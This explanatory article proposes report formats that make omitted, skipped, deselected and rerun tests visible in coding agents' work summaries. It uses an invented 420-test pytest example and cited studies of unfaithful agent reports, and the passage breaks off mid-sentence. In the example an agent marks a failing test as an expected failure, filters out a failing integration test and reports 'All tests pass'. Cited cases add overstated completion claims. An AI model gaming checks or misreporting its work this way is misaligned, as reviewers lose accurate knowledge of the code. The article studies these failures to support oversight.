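# Report formats that show omitted, skipped and rerun tests in coding agents' summaries

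## How a test run becomes an agent's summary

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to carry out a software task. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* explains that a language model chooses the actions, while a surrounding program, the harness, manages the tools and their results. At the end, the agent writes a work report, which may be a final message to the person who set the task or the description of a pull request (a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging it into the project). Work reports often include a line about tests, such as "all tests pass".

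A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the outcome. For example, a test might give a price of 100 to a function that adds 8% sales tax, and fail unless the result is 108. An integration test checks several parts working together, often with a real database, so it tends to be slower and more fragile. A test runner is the program that finds, selects and runs tests and prints their results. The examples below use pytest, a widely used runner for Python. The full suite is every test that a repository (a project's code and its recorded history) defines at a stated commit (a saved version), whether or not a given command runs it. Many projects also use continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically runs the project's checks on each proposed change.

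### Three runs of a 420-test suite

In an invented example, an agent has to get a repository's 420 tests to pass. It runs them all, and five tests, A, B, C, D and E, fail. The agent fixes the code behind A and B. It marks C as an expected failure, so the test runner won't fail the run when C fails. It also changes its command to exclude 30 integration tests, including D. On the next run, E still fails. The agent runs the same command again without changing anything, and E passes.

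| | Passed | Failed | Skipped | Expected failures | Deselected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 401 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 420 |
| Run 2 | 378 | 1 (E) | 8 | 3 | 30 | 420 |
| Run 3 | 379 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 30 | 420 |

The agent then writes: "All tests pass (379 passed)."

If no other test changed its result, a little arithmetic shows what the 30 excluded tests were. Skips fell from 12 to 8, so four of the 30 were tests that the runner had skipped in run 1 anyway. One was D. The remaining 25 had passed. (Take 25 from 401, add A and B, and you get the 378 of run 2.)

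### From a test file to a sentence

Test E is a good one to follow because it makes it through every stage.

The runner first has to find each test. By default, pytest searches the current directory and everything below it for files whose names start with `test_` or end with `_test.py`, and collects the tests inside. Tests can be lost accidentally at this stage if someone renames a file, runs the command from a subfolder, or inherits a settings file that lists paths to ignore. This is the worst stage at which to lose a test, because the loss leaves no trace. pytest's *Changing standard (Python) test discovery* gives an example of a command that makes pytest ignore four of nine test files, and the output ends with only "5 passed". If the agent had ignored its integration tests this way, run 3 would have shown 379 passed, 8 skipped and 3 expected failures, with nothing to suggest that another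 30 tests existed.

The runner then applies the command's filters. A developer or an agent can select tests by keyword or by a marker such as "slow", or exclude single tests by name. E gets through the filter and D doesn't. Since the runner had already found D, it counts D as deselected and prints the total. A small difference in the command therefore determines whether a reader of the output can see the gap. If the agent filters out everything with an "integration" marker, the runner reports 30 deselected tests. If the agent points the runner at the folder of unit tests instead, there is no such count, because the runner never searches the other folders.

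The runner now executes the remaining tests, except for skipped tests, which a marker or a condition in the code prevents from finishing. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* gives two ordinary reasons for skipping a test: it is for Windows and the machine runs another operating system, or it needs a database that isn't available. Coding agents often work in a stripped-down environment, where a test that would run on a developer's laptop may be skipped unnoticed.

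The runner records a result for each test it executes. E fails in run 2 and passes in run 3 on identical code, which makes it a flaky test. The test may be badly written, or the program may have a real fault that only shows up sometimes, and two runs aren't enough to tell which. C fails just as it did in run 1, but the runner now reports it as "xfailed", meaning an expected failure. The pytest guide recommends this label for features not yet built and bugs not yet fixed, with the aim of "keeping the test suite green". A maintainer can reasonably decide to use it that way, but here the agent made the decision, during a task meant to deal with the failures.

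After the last verdict, pytest prints a summary line. For run 3 it would be `379 passed, 8 skipped, 30 deselected, 3 xfailed`, followed by the time taken. The line gives only a count for each category. Unless the command asks for more, pytest names only the tests that failed or hit an error, so it doesn't name C or the eight skipped tests. In pytest's source code, the line turns red for failures and errors and yellow for warnings or unexpected passes (tests marked as expected failures that passed). Skips, deselections and expected failures don't affect the colour, so run 3's line is green, assuming no warnings. The runner also returns an exit code, a number that other programs use to decide whether a command succeeded. Run 3 returns 0, which pytest's *Exit codes* defines as "All tests were collected and passed successfully", wording very close to the agent's sentence.

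The summary line also covers one command only. Nothing in the output of run 3 records that E failed a moment earlier.

In the last stage, the agent writes its summary and reduces four numbers to one. Sometimes it hasn't read the whole output. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left a note that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and Biome can print the same note alongside a list of problems.

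### A true number and a wrong impression

The number 379 is correct, and anyone who repeats the agent's command will probably get it again unless the flaky test fails. But a reviewer who knew that five tests were failing and then reads "All tests pass (379 passed)" will conclude that the agent fixed five problems, when it fixed only two. C still fails, D has not run since the code changed, and E passed on a second try with no changes in between.

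The 25 excluded tests that used to pass also matter, and they are easier to overlook than D. The agent edited code to fix A and B, and such edits often break other things. Integration tests exist partly to catch this. None of those 25 tests has a result on the new code, so a reviewer can't tell from the report whether they still pass.

CI may or may not show the reviewer what the agent's run missed. If the agent excluded the integration tests only in the command it typed, a CI service that runs the full suite will run D and show the failure. If the agent excluded them in the project's settings file, that change is part of the pull request, and CI may leave out the same 30 tests. The mark on C is in the test code, so it applies in CI either way, and CI will show no failure for C.

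A sentence about test results can be false, unsupported or incomplete. "All 420 tests pass" would be false, because run 3 contradicts it. "The integration tests still work" would be unsupported, because no run since the edit has included them, though it might be true. Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records do, and they point out that lack of support doesn't make a claim false. "379 tests passed" is true and fully supported, but incomplete because it leaves out what the reviewer needed to know.

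The agent's sentence is false if "all" means every test in the repository, but true if it means every test the runner executed without an expected-failure mark. This ambiguity matters less than it seems to, because the reviewer would be no better off if the agent deleted the first three words. Somebody checking the report claim by claim would find one claim, compare it with the log and approve it.

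Report formats mainly address omissions. A blank field for deselected tests makes an omission visible in a way that free prose doesn't. Later sections cover four conventions that each restore information lost between the test file and the agent's summary: a full-suite denominator, a list of tests that did not run or were expected to fail, a history of failed runs, and software-generated test reports. These conventions do less to prevent false claims, since an agent can enter a wrong number in a field as easily as in a paragraph, although software-generated reports help with this.

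They also do little when a report's problem lies outside the tests. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done." But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy. Even an accurate test table would not have revealed this mistake. In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup and tested it alone with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin initialised in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it should now start normally. The user tried it immediately and it hung again. A list of tests run would have helped only if it recorded that the client was a mock.

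### How often work reports go wrong

Coding agents' reports quite often make claims that the session records don't support, though the figure depends heavily on what one counts. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of 6,000 real coding-agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers. They took one complete report from each session that had one and kept the 435 that were clearly accounts of work. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. In 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradict or one that asserts more than the records establish. They did not label a claim unfaithful merely because a test was absent. Of the affected reports, 62 had one such claim, 43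 had two and 57 had three or more. If anything, the share is low for this sample, because they left a claim unresolved when its evidence was missing but still counted its report in the total. The share may not carry over to company code, because the developers in the dataset had opted into public logging and are early adopters.

The same study's breakdown of error types comes from a different set of 339 claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstate task success, 45 (13.3%) misreport an observation, such as a count or the result of a check, and 42 (12.4%) give a faulty technical explanation. Another 28 (8.3%) misattribute evidence; one agent announced that production was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result belonged to an older version of the code. (The shares add up to slightly over 100% because a claim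 can fall into more than one category.) Only 21 of the 339 claims misread the outcome of a check, which one might first suspect behind a bad "tests pass". Far more often, the agent did something real but overstated what it had achieved. The set leans towards errors that users noticed, so it may underrepresent statements that are true but omit something, since those are hard to notice.

Another analysis covered 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the analysts' own use of coding agents. The analysts used a language model to judge each transcript against a written rubric for overselling, which covers misleading or overconfident statements about the state of the work. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. That is about a twentieth of Yang and colleagues' figure, which comes from the same dataset, so a different population of developers can't explain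 the difference.

Most of the gap comes from different thresholds. Yang and colleagues count any unfaithful claim, including a wrong tally of to-do files. The other figure counts only severe overselling, which had to be flagrant, as when an agent reads a failing test and then reports success, or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Doubtful cases were classed as not severe, and a severe flag stood only after a second model had generated arguments against it. One figure is also a share of reports and the other a share of sessions, but a session can contain many reports, which should push the session figure up.

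The agent with 420 tests would probably count toward the larger figure but not the smaller one. Its change is still waiting for review, and a judge would have little reason to call its report flagrant unless its recorded reasoning showed that it had excluded D to get a clean result. The rubric's example of accurate reporting is an agent that stated in one sentence that 256 tests had passed and 8 integration tests were deselected. The rubric has a separate heading for weakening checks on the agent's own work, which covers marking a failing test as an expected failure or narrowing a run until it passes. Severe cases under that heading turned up in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions.

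Staged tasks allow a stricter comparison because the experimenter has a full log of what the agent did. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and harness six small coding scenarios, three times each, and compared every final message with the agent's command log. He counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests pass without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of its 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2, while most combinations never did. Eighteen runs is a small sample, and the count combines three different lapses, so it gives no separate rate for test claims. It would also not include the agent in the running example, which ran its tests three times.

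*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of those episodes. This figure isn't comparable to the ones above because it is a share of complaints and doesn't directly measure what fraction of reports are inaccurate. If a developer doesn't notice an omission, there is no complaint to count. Self-reporting problems grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of episodes fell, but the growth is not statistically significant within editor-based or command-line sessions taken separately.

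None of these numbers measures how often test claims are true but incomplete. Omissions are harder to count than misstatements, as the 8,600-session analysis found, because a judge has to check the entire transcript for what the report should have mentioned. The nearest thing to a practical hint comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents to order. For some tasks, it compared the builder's final report with the recorded actions. Nine reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed completion. Another 21 admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of a gap deserves more trust than its claim that there are none.

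## Stating the full-suite denominator

"379 passed" is only the top half of a fraction. The bottom half, the denominator, is the number of tests against which the agent states its passes. There are at least four candidates:

- The base count is the number of tests the repository defines at the base commit, the version of the code from which the agent started.
- The collected count is the number the runner finds now, after the agent's edits and before any filter.
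- The selected count is the number left after the command's filters.
- The verdict count is the number of tests that ended in an ordinary pass or failure.

| Denominator | Run 1 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base count | 401 of 420 (95.5%) | 379 of 420 (90.2%) |
| Collected count | 401 of 420 (95.5%) | 379 of 420 (90.2%) |
| Selected count | 401 of 420 (95.5%) | 379 of 390 (97.2%) |
| Verdict count | 401 of 406 (98.8%) | 379 of 379 (100%) |

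Whether the agent seems to have made progress depends on the row. On the base count, the share of passing tests fell by about five points, because A, B and E were added to the passes while 25 tests that used to pass dropped out of the run. On the selected count, the share rose. The verdict count is the least useful of the four because an agent can always reach 100% by moving failing tests into some other category, so "379 of 379" means only that no test was counted as failed.

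The base count and the collected count agree here only because the agent neither added nor removed tests. If it had written 40 new tests that all passed, the pass rate based on the collected count would have risen to 419 of 460, or 91.1%, even though the agent had repaired nothing more. The summary should therefore state the base count and list any new tests on a separate line.

Denominators can shift in research results too. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) measured how often an agent's patches broke tests that had been passing. Without the paper's tool, 26 of 86 patches (30%) broke at least one such test. With the tool, 25 of 74 did (34%). The rate rose even though the count fell, because the agent with the tool more often submitted no patch, and the denominator excluded those tasks.

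### The accounting identity

Every test in the full suite should end up in exactly one category:

full suite = passed + failed + errors + skipped + expected failures + unexpected passes + deselected + never reached

An error here means something outside the test itself failed, such as the code that prepares its data. A test is "never reached" if the runner selected it but stopped before running it. For run 3 the sum is 379 + 0 + 0 + 8 + 3 + 0 + 30 + 0 = 420. A demonstration file in pytest's guide to its output gives a smaller example of the same sum, in which the runner collects six items and the last line counts one test in each of six categories.

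To use the identity, a reader adds up the categories and compares the total with the base count. If the agent had told the runner to ignore the integration tests' folder, the categories in run 3 would add up to only 390, which is 30 short of the base count of 420. A reader could easily see this gap without ever having opened the test folder.

This check only works if the base count comes from somewhere other than the final run. Most runners can list tests without executing them, so the agent, or preferably the system around it, can list them at the base commit with no filters and the project's settings at that commit. The "never reached" count also needs its own evidence, because if the agent calculates it by subtracting the other counts from 420, the sum will always balance and the check is useless. Any tests that remain unaccounted for should be reported as unexplained.

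When the agent has added or removed tests, the left-hand side becomes the base count, plus tests added, minus tests removed.

### Hard cases

A deleted test is the worst case, because the reported counts still add up. If the agent had deleted D and deselected the other 29 integration tests, the runner would collect 419 tests and account for all 419. The reader could detect the loss only by comparing that total with the base count of 420. If the agent also added a trivial passing test, the total would return to 420, and the reader would need the tests' names. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents long chains of requests, freezes the list of test names in advance, so a deleted or renamed test counts as missing. Because this makes a harmless rename look like a loss, an agent that renames tests should list the old and new names side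 by side.

Parametrised tests can shrink in the same way. A developer writes one test function and a list of inputs, and the runner counts each input as a separate test. If the sales-tax test runs on 12 prices and the agent removes the one that fails, the suite drops from 420 tests to 419, but every test function is still there. The base count should therefore count cases, not functions. Counting lines of output doesn't work either, because pytest by default combines skipped cases of one test into one line when they share a reason.

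In several other cases the sum comes out too low. Suppose the agent leaves a typo in a module imported by a test file that contains 14 tests. The runner can't load the file, so it doesn't find those tests. By default pytest aborts the run with exit code 2, which is hard to miss. But if a developer or an agent sets it to continue, it runs the other 406 tests and reports a single error for the file. The total is then 407, which is 13 short of the base count. Someone using the collected count as the denominator would see no gap.

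*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a more extreme case. An agent working on pytest's own code deleted the return value of a function pytest uses at startup, so none of the four checks reached its test. Gao records such a result as unknown, and a missing or unknown result can't count towards completion. That agent didn't claim to have finished, but another, working on the web framework Django, claimed a fix after both test suites it had requested came back unknown.

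Many runners can also stop at the first failure, which is useful while debugging. If the hundredth test fails, the summary reads "1 failed, 99 passed", which looks like a 99% pass rate even though the runner never reached the other 320 tests.

Large projects often split a suite across machines. If four machines each run 105 tests of a 420-test suite and one crashes before uploading its results, the other three report only 315 tests in total, possibly all passing. Adding up the deselected tests can also give the wrong total. If each machine finds all 420 tests and filters them down to its own 105, it reports 315 as deselected, and the four reports add up to 1,260. Whoever combines the reports has to merge them test by test before counting.

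The sum can also come out too high. A test may pass and then hit an error in its teardown, the clean-up code that closes files or empties a database. Pytest counts one pass and one error for that test, so the total becomes 421. The extra count is harmless by itself, but it can hide a missing test by bringing the total back to 420. Giving each test one final status, the worst it received, prevents this.

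Cached results still add up to the right total, but they can make it unclear which version of the code that total describes. Some build tools reuse a test's stored result if they detect no change in anything the test depends on. This is usually sensible, though the tool may not know about a change in an outside service. A report can list "300 passed in this run, 79 passed from cache" and give the code version behind the cached results. Gao is stricter and counts a pass only if the record ties it to the exact final version of the source.

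Finally, a run can collect no tests, perhaps because the agent mistyped a path. "No tests failed" is then true, and the pass rate is zero divided by zero. Pytest returns exit code 5 in this case, but if the agent pipes the output through another program to shorten it, the shell usually returns that program's exit code instead. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature in stages, labels such runs "collected no tests" and separates them from passes and failures, and a work report should do the same.

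### The TAP plan line

For decades, test tools have been able to declare how many results to expect. The Test Anything Protocol (TAP), a plain-text format for test results, developed from the test script for the first version of Perl. Each result is a line starting with `ok` or `not ok`, and a separate line, called the plan, gives the expected number of results, which would be `1..420` in the running example. If the test program stops after 300 results without reporting an error, the program reading the output can detect that 120 are missing.

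*TAP14*, the current specification of the Test Anything Protocol, gives an example with a plan of `1..6` and only five results, two of them failures. Perl's own tool reports tests 1, 3 and 6 as failed and gives the score as 50% okay. Counting only the five reported results would give three out of five, or 60%. TAP keeps the missing test in the denominator and treats it as a failure, and a reader of an agent's report would want the same.

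The plan must appear exactly once, either before all the results or after all of them, and a program reading the output must treat a missing plan as a failed test. (The Test Anything Protocol's older specification, *TAP*, is inconsistent, saying that the plan must appear once and, a few lines later, that it is optional.) The test numbers must also match the plan, so three passing results numbered 2, 4 and 1 fail against a plan of `1..3`.

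A plan at the end is weaker than one at the start. TAP allows it because some programs can't know their total in advance, such as one that looks up a list of servers and tests each in turn. A final plan still catches a crash, since a program that crashes won't print one, but it only counts the tests that ran. If the agent filtered out 30 tests, a final plan of `1..390` would still match the output. A plan at the start has the same flaw if the runner calculates it after filtering. An agent's report therefore needs to compare the number of tests that ran with the number at the base commit, which TAP doesn't supply.

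The plan also checks only that each test has a result. A skipped test counts as `ok`, so one of the Test Anything Protocol's examples meets its plan of five tests even though the program ran one and skipped four. A plan of `1..0` means that the program skipped every test, and this doesn't count as a failure either. The format does handle early stops well. In another example, the plan is `1..573`, the first test can't connect to a database, and the program prints "Bail out!" with the reason. A reader can see that the other 572 tests never ran, and why.

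### When the full suite takes hours

An obvious objection is that a three-hour test run after every small edit is impractical, and some project maintainers tell agents to avoid it. PSI, a Swiss research institute, tells coding agents in one of its projects "Do not run the whole suite", because it takes far too long and CI runs it on every push anyway. Agents working on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have similar instructions, as given in a housekeeping change titled *chore*. They are told to run the changed component's tests first, and to run the complete suite only if shared code has changed and only after asking the user.

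There is also some evidence that agents already run too many tests. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed four frontier models at points in a task where a full-suite run was more than the task required. When the instructions didn't say how much checking to do, the models chose the excessive option in 81–91% of the actions in which they tested, checked or submitted, mostly by running the full suite. Successful runs with excess checking took about 1.46 times as long as successful runs of the same tasks without it, and the excess checking did not improve the success rate. I don't read this as proof that full-suite runs are a waste, because the study judges success by each task's own final check, which may not cover damage elsewhere in the repository.

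Even when running all 420 tests would take too long, the report can still state the total, because listing tests is usually quick. An agent that has to fill in "passed out of 420" may take it as an instruction to run them all. Wording the field as "Defined: 420. Run: __. Passed: __." avoids this.

A targeted run is a deliberate choice to run only part of the suite, and an honest report of one might read:

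> I ran 64 of the project's 420 tests, and all 64 passed. I chose every test that imports `tax.py`, directly or through another module, because the full suite takes about three hours. I did not run the other 356 tests, which include all 30 integration tests. CI will run the full suite on push, but there is no result yet.

The selection rule should be precise enough that someone else could apply it and get the same 64 tests. "Ran the relevant tests" is too vague, and so is "the right test suites", a phrase from OpenAI's advice on what Codex should run, if an agent just repeats it in its report. Precision also lets a reviewer object to the rule. For instance, the rule above would miss an integration test that reaches the tax code over a network connection without importing it.

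Alonso and colleagues point out that running only the tests near a change misses indirect dependencies. Their tool instead maps source files to tests using file names, imports and chains of function calls. On 100 tasks with a small open-weight model, giving the agent this map and instructions for using it reduced the share of previously passing tests that its patches broke from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling the agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests to check, raised the share to 9.94%. The result may not carry over to stronger models. The tool also selects at most 50 tests by default, and a report that relies on it should mention that limit if the run hit it.

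Readers should check the reason for a selection as carefully as the rule. In the running example, the agent might say it left out the 30 integration tests because they need a database that isn't available. But 26 of them ran in run 1, when 25 passed and D failed, so a database was evidently available then. An honest report would include the fact that D was failing when the agent excluded the group.

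### Complete counts and correct code

Even "420 of 420 passed" shows only that the code passes those 420 tests. Whether it also shows that the code does what the user asked depends on what the tests check, and partly on who wrote them.

In one of Cuadron and Gupta's cases, an agent reported a perfect test count after making a mistake. Their benchmark sends an agent 20 requests in a row on the same project and grades each with hidden tests. Claude Fable 5 had to add one function to a Python library. Two of the project's own tests were already failing, because they were out of date and the benchmark had withheld the developers' newer versions. The agent confirmed that the failures predated its work, but changed the code to satisfy the old tests anyway and reported "All 87 tests pass". The change broke behaviour that two earlier requests had asked for. The code would have been better if the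 agent had left the two tests failing and named them in a report of 85 out of 87, although that count would have looked worse. Asking agents for a full-suite denominator could encourage this mistake if reviewers treat anything under 100% as a fault.

Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 submissions that failed the hidden tests and 300 that passed, from five models, to see how often a passing run precedes a mistake. In 184 of the 300 failures, the agent's last test run passed and it claimed success. That last run was the repository suite in 93 of the 184 cases, and the agent's own script or a targeted run in the rest. "Repository suite" here includes runs of selected existing test files, as long as the agent hadn't written them during that request, so not all 93 were full runs. Still, in about half of the 184 cases, the agent had relied on the project's tests and not on its own.

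Agents ran the repository suite slightly more often before failures (85%) than before successes (80%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The suite can still be useful, because agents normally fix the problems they find with it before submitting, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones it can't detect. The hidden tests for a new feature also check new behaviour that the old tests had no reason to cover.

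Better reporting would have helped in some cases. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions, the agent's output had named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the last mention of that test showed it failing.

Wang and colleagues found a similarly weak link between agents' final checks and hidden tests. Across ten agents, 52.7% of stages that ended on a green self-test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of those that ended on a red one and 50.4% of all stages. A green self-test was least reliable when the previous stage had failed, as only 24.5% of those stages passed. Agents rarely noticed the earlier error, and their tests seldom covered it.

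When an agent writes tests for its own code, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 stages where the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the agent had received a specification that explicitly stated the first expectation its code failed to meet. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that in 11.1% of the sessions it examined, the agent kept faulty expectations in its tests. The finished suite could then pass even though the code still contained an error.

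A report should therefore keep the two groups apart, for example "Project tests: 379 of 420 passed. Tests written for this change: 40 of 40 passed." The 40 new tests show that the code does what the agent thinks it should. The 379 passes are better evidence that the change didn't break existing behaviour, provided the agent didn't edit those tests, but how much better depends on how well the project's tests catch faults. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured the existing test suites of open-source agent projects by their mutation score, the share of small, deliberately planted faults that a suite catches. Scores averaged 33.6% and ranged from 3.58% to 70.94%. In a project near the bottom of that range, even running every test would miss most such faults.

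## Listing deselected, skipped and expected-failure tests

In run 3, 41 of the suite's 420 tests did not pass: 30 were deselected, 8 were skipped and 3 were expected failures. These counts don't show which tests the agent itself excluded, and each label covers more situations than its name suggests.

### What each status means

| Status | Who decides | When | Does the test's code run? |
|---|---|---|---|
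| Deselected | Whoever wrote the command or the project's settings | After the runner finds the test and before it runs any | No |
| Skipped | Whoever wrote the marker or condition in the test code | While the runner is finding, setting up or running the test | No, or only as far as the skip |
| Expected failure | Whoever marked the test | Before the run, though the mark takes effect on the result | Usually |
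| Unexpected pass | Nobody; a test with an expected-failure mark passes | When the test finishes | Yes |

Tests are deselected by a filter, and a keyword filter can deselect more tests than intended. According to pytest's guide to running tests, keyword filters ignore case and match any part of a file, class or test name. An agent that uses `-k "not slow"` to exclude slow tests will also deselect `test_slowest_route`. A maintainer may also have put the filter in the project's settings file, so the agent isn't necessarily responsible for a deselected test.

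Skips come from the test code. A developer can mark a test to be skipped always or only under a condition, such as an old version of Python. Pytest checks this condition while it collects the tests. The test or its setup can also call `pytest.skip()` partway through, after some of the test's code has run.

Pytest counts skips differently depending on how a whole file is skipped. A file-wide marker adds one skip for each test in the file. But if the file calls `pytest.skip()` at the top, or skips because a library isn't installed, pytest stops before it finds the tests and, according to its source code, adds one skip for the whole file. Suppose the agent had excluded its 30 integration tests by calling `pytest.skip()` at the top of a single file that held them all. Run 3 would have shown 379 passed, 9 skipped and 3 expected failures. The number of skips would have fallen from 12 in run 1,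 and the only sign of the change would have been the 29 tests missing from the total.

A test marked as an expected failure normally runs to the end, but pytest's guide to skipping gives two exceptions. A developer can tell pytest not to run the test at all, which is useful if it crashes Python, or can write the test to stop partway and be reported as an expected failure. Pytest counts both as "xfailed", so "3 xfailed" may include tests that never ran or stopped early.

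By default the mark also accepts any kind of failure. Test C might fail because a total is off by a cent. If the agent's next edit makes the same function crash, C still counts as an expected failure and the summary line doesn't change. A developer can prevent this by naming the exception the test should fail with, and pytest then treats any other exception as an ordinary failure. An agent with a good reason to mark C should do the same.

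An unexpected pass doesn't fail the run by default either, so a test with an ordinary expected-failure mark can't fail the run. If the agent had marked the flaky test E this way, runs 2 and 3 would both have succeeded, with E as an expected failure in one and an unexpected pass in the other. A "strict" mark makes an unexpected pass fail the run, but an expected failure still doesn't. Pytest 9 added an optional strict mode that makes these marks strict across the whole project and turns on some other checks, according to the release notes in Arch Linux's *chore(deps): update dependency pytest to v9*.

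Ganssle (2021), in *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, makes a good case for these marks. A marked test serves as an acceptance criterion for the missing behaviour, and it can alert developers when an unrelated change fixes a known bug. The alert only works if somebody notices the unexpected pass, which is a reason to make the marks strict. Strict marks don't help with C, though, because they only catch unexpected passes and C still fails. A reviewer can add `--runxfail` to the command to make pytest ignore all such marks. Run 3 would then show C and the two tests that already had marks as ordinary failures.

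### What pytest names and what it only counts

Pytest's `-r` option adds categories to the default list of failures and errors, each with its own letter: `s` for skips, `x` for expected failures and `X` for unexpected passes. The shorthand `-ra` covers everything except passes. It improves the report with little effort, and some projects make it the default. Levin did so in a change titled *pytest*, on the grounds that it helps to see those three groups.

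The extra lines vary in detail. For an expected failure, pytest prints the test's name and the reason, if the developer wrote one. For a skip, it prints a number in brackets, a file, usually a line number, and the reason, for example `SKIPPED [1] test_example.py:22: skipping this test`. The number counts the skips that share a location and a reason, which pytest merges into one line. If 26 tests skip through the same setup function because there is no database, pytest prints one line with `[26]` and the setup function's location, but no test names. If a 27th test skips for the same reason in the same place, only the number changes. The option `--no-fold-skipped` gives each skipped test its own line.

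Pytest's `-r` option has no letter for deselected tests. Pytest has their names in memory when it prints the summary, but it prints only the count, and even `-rA` ("all") leaves the names out. This is unfortunate because a filter is the easiest exclusion for an agent to add, since it takes a few characters in a command and no file edits.

The agent can still get the names easily by listing the suite with and without its filter and comparing the results. `pytest --collect-only -q` produces these lists without running the tests. With the filter from run 3, the listing would end with `390/420 tests collected (30 deselected)`. If the filter excludes all tests marked "integration", listing only those tests gives the 30 names directly.

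### SKIP and TODO in the Test Anything Protocol

The Test Anything Protocol has two similar labels, which it calls directives, and puts them on the same line as the result. In that format, C and one of the skipped tests might look like this:

```
not ok 57 - test C # TODO not fixed yet
ok 58 - Windows file paths # SKIP needs Windows
```

TODO corresponds roughly to an expected failure. It marks a feature to build or a bug to fix, and a program reading the results must not count a failing TODO test as a failure. SKIP is broader than a pytest skip because it can mean either that the test didn't run or that it ran and the project is ignoring the result for now. There is no directive for a test that the command deselected, so such a test has no line in the results.

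This format has an advantage over pytest's for honest reporting. C's line still begins with "not ok" and gives the reason beside it, so anyone who copies the line into a summary copies both. The specification also recommends that programs list TODO tests as "items needing work" and SKIP tests as "not tested", where appropriate. Pytest has the same information but doesn't list it by default.

If a TODO test starts to pass, the program may report this so that a developer can turn it back into a normal test, but it doesn't have to. There is no equivalent of a strict mark.

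### What to put in each entry

Counts can stay the same while the tests behind them change. If the agent had repaired one of the two older expected failures, removed its mark, and marked C instead, the summary would still have read "2 xfailed", as in run 1. Counts can also look better for a bad reason, as when the agent's filter cut skips from 12 to 8.

A useful entry therefore gives the name of the test or group, the reason for the exclusion, who set it, and whether it predates the agent's change. For run 3, the entries would be:

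| Test or group | Status in run 3 | Reason | Set by | Result in run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Expected failure | Still fails, not fixed | Agent | Failed |
| D | Deselected | Integration tests left out | Agent | Failed |
| 25 integration tests | Deselected | Same filter | Agent | Passed |
| 4 integration tests | Deselected | Same filter | Agent | Skipped |
| 8 tests | Skipped | Windows only | Project | Skipped |
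| 2 tests | Expected failure | Known bugs | Project | Expected failure |

The first four rows contain 31 tests that the agent newly excluded or marked. The last two contain 10 standing cases, which had the same status for the same reason before the agent started. The summary line doesn't show this distinction, which matters more to a reviewer than whether a test was deselected, skipped or expected to fail.

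The four integration tests in the fourth row are a borderline case, since they had no pass or fail result in run 1 either. They still belong with the new exclusions, because the agent's filter will exclude them even if somebody later supplies whatever they were missing.

The reason should state a fact about the test or its environment. "Known issue" is too vague, and "needed to get the suite green" describes the agent's goal rather than the test. Pytest can't reliably fill this field, because it lets developers omit the reason from most skip and expected-failure marks.

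"Set by" needs some care because disclosure is easily confused with permission. Under the rubric used in the analysis of 8,600 coding sessions, an exclusion the agent had disclosed still counted as a weakened check unless the user had knowingly authorised that particular exclusion. A general "just get it done" wasn't enough. If the user approved an exclusion, the entry should name the user's instruction.

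An agent's claims are least reliable in the last field. The same analysis found that agents often justified leaving tests out by calling the failures pre-existing or unrelated to their change, but seldom checked whether they were pre-existing. The table above therefore gives each test's result in run 1, which anyone can look up. If the agent has no run from before its edits, the accurate entry is "unknown".

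### 256 passed, 8 deselected

The 8,600-session analysis used one report as its model of accuracy. A user had pasted output from a CI run in which a test failed because a configuration file lacked a required list. The agent restored the list, ran the tests and wrote "All 256 tests pass, 8 integration tests deselected as expected". Both numbers matched the runner's output, and the agent had used the same command as the user's CI.

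This is much better than "all tests pass" because the reader learns how many tests didn't run and roughly what kind they were. It is only a few words longer, so brevity is a poor reason to leave this out.

Even so, the sentence doesn't identify the eight tests or give their last known results. "As expected" suggests that the exclusion was there before, but leaves out who expected it and why. Because CI used the same filter, a reader can't tell whether those eight tests ever run anywhere.

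None of this did any harm in that session, since the filter was the project's own. But the agent with 420 tests could borrow the wording and write "All 379 tests pass, 30 integration tests deselected as expected, 8 skipped, 3 expected failures". Every number would be right, and the reader would still not know that D was failing when the agent filtered it out, or that one of the expected failures was new. A better version is:

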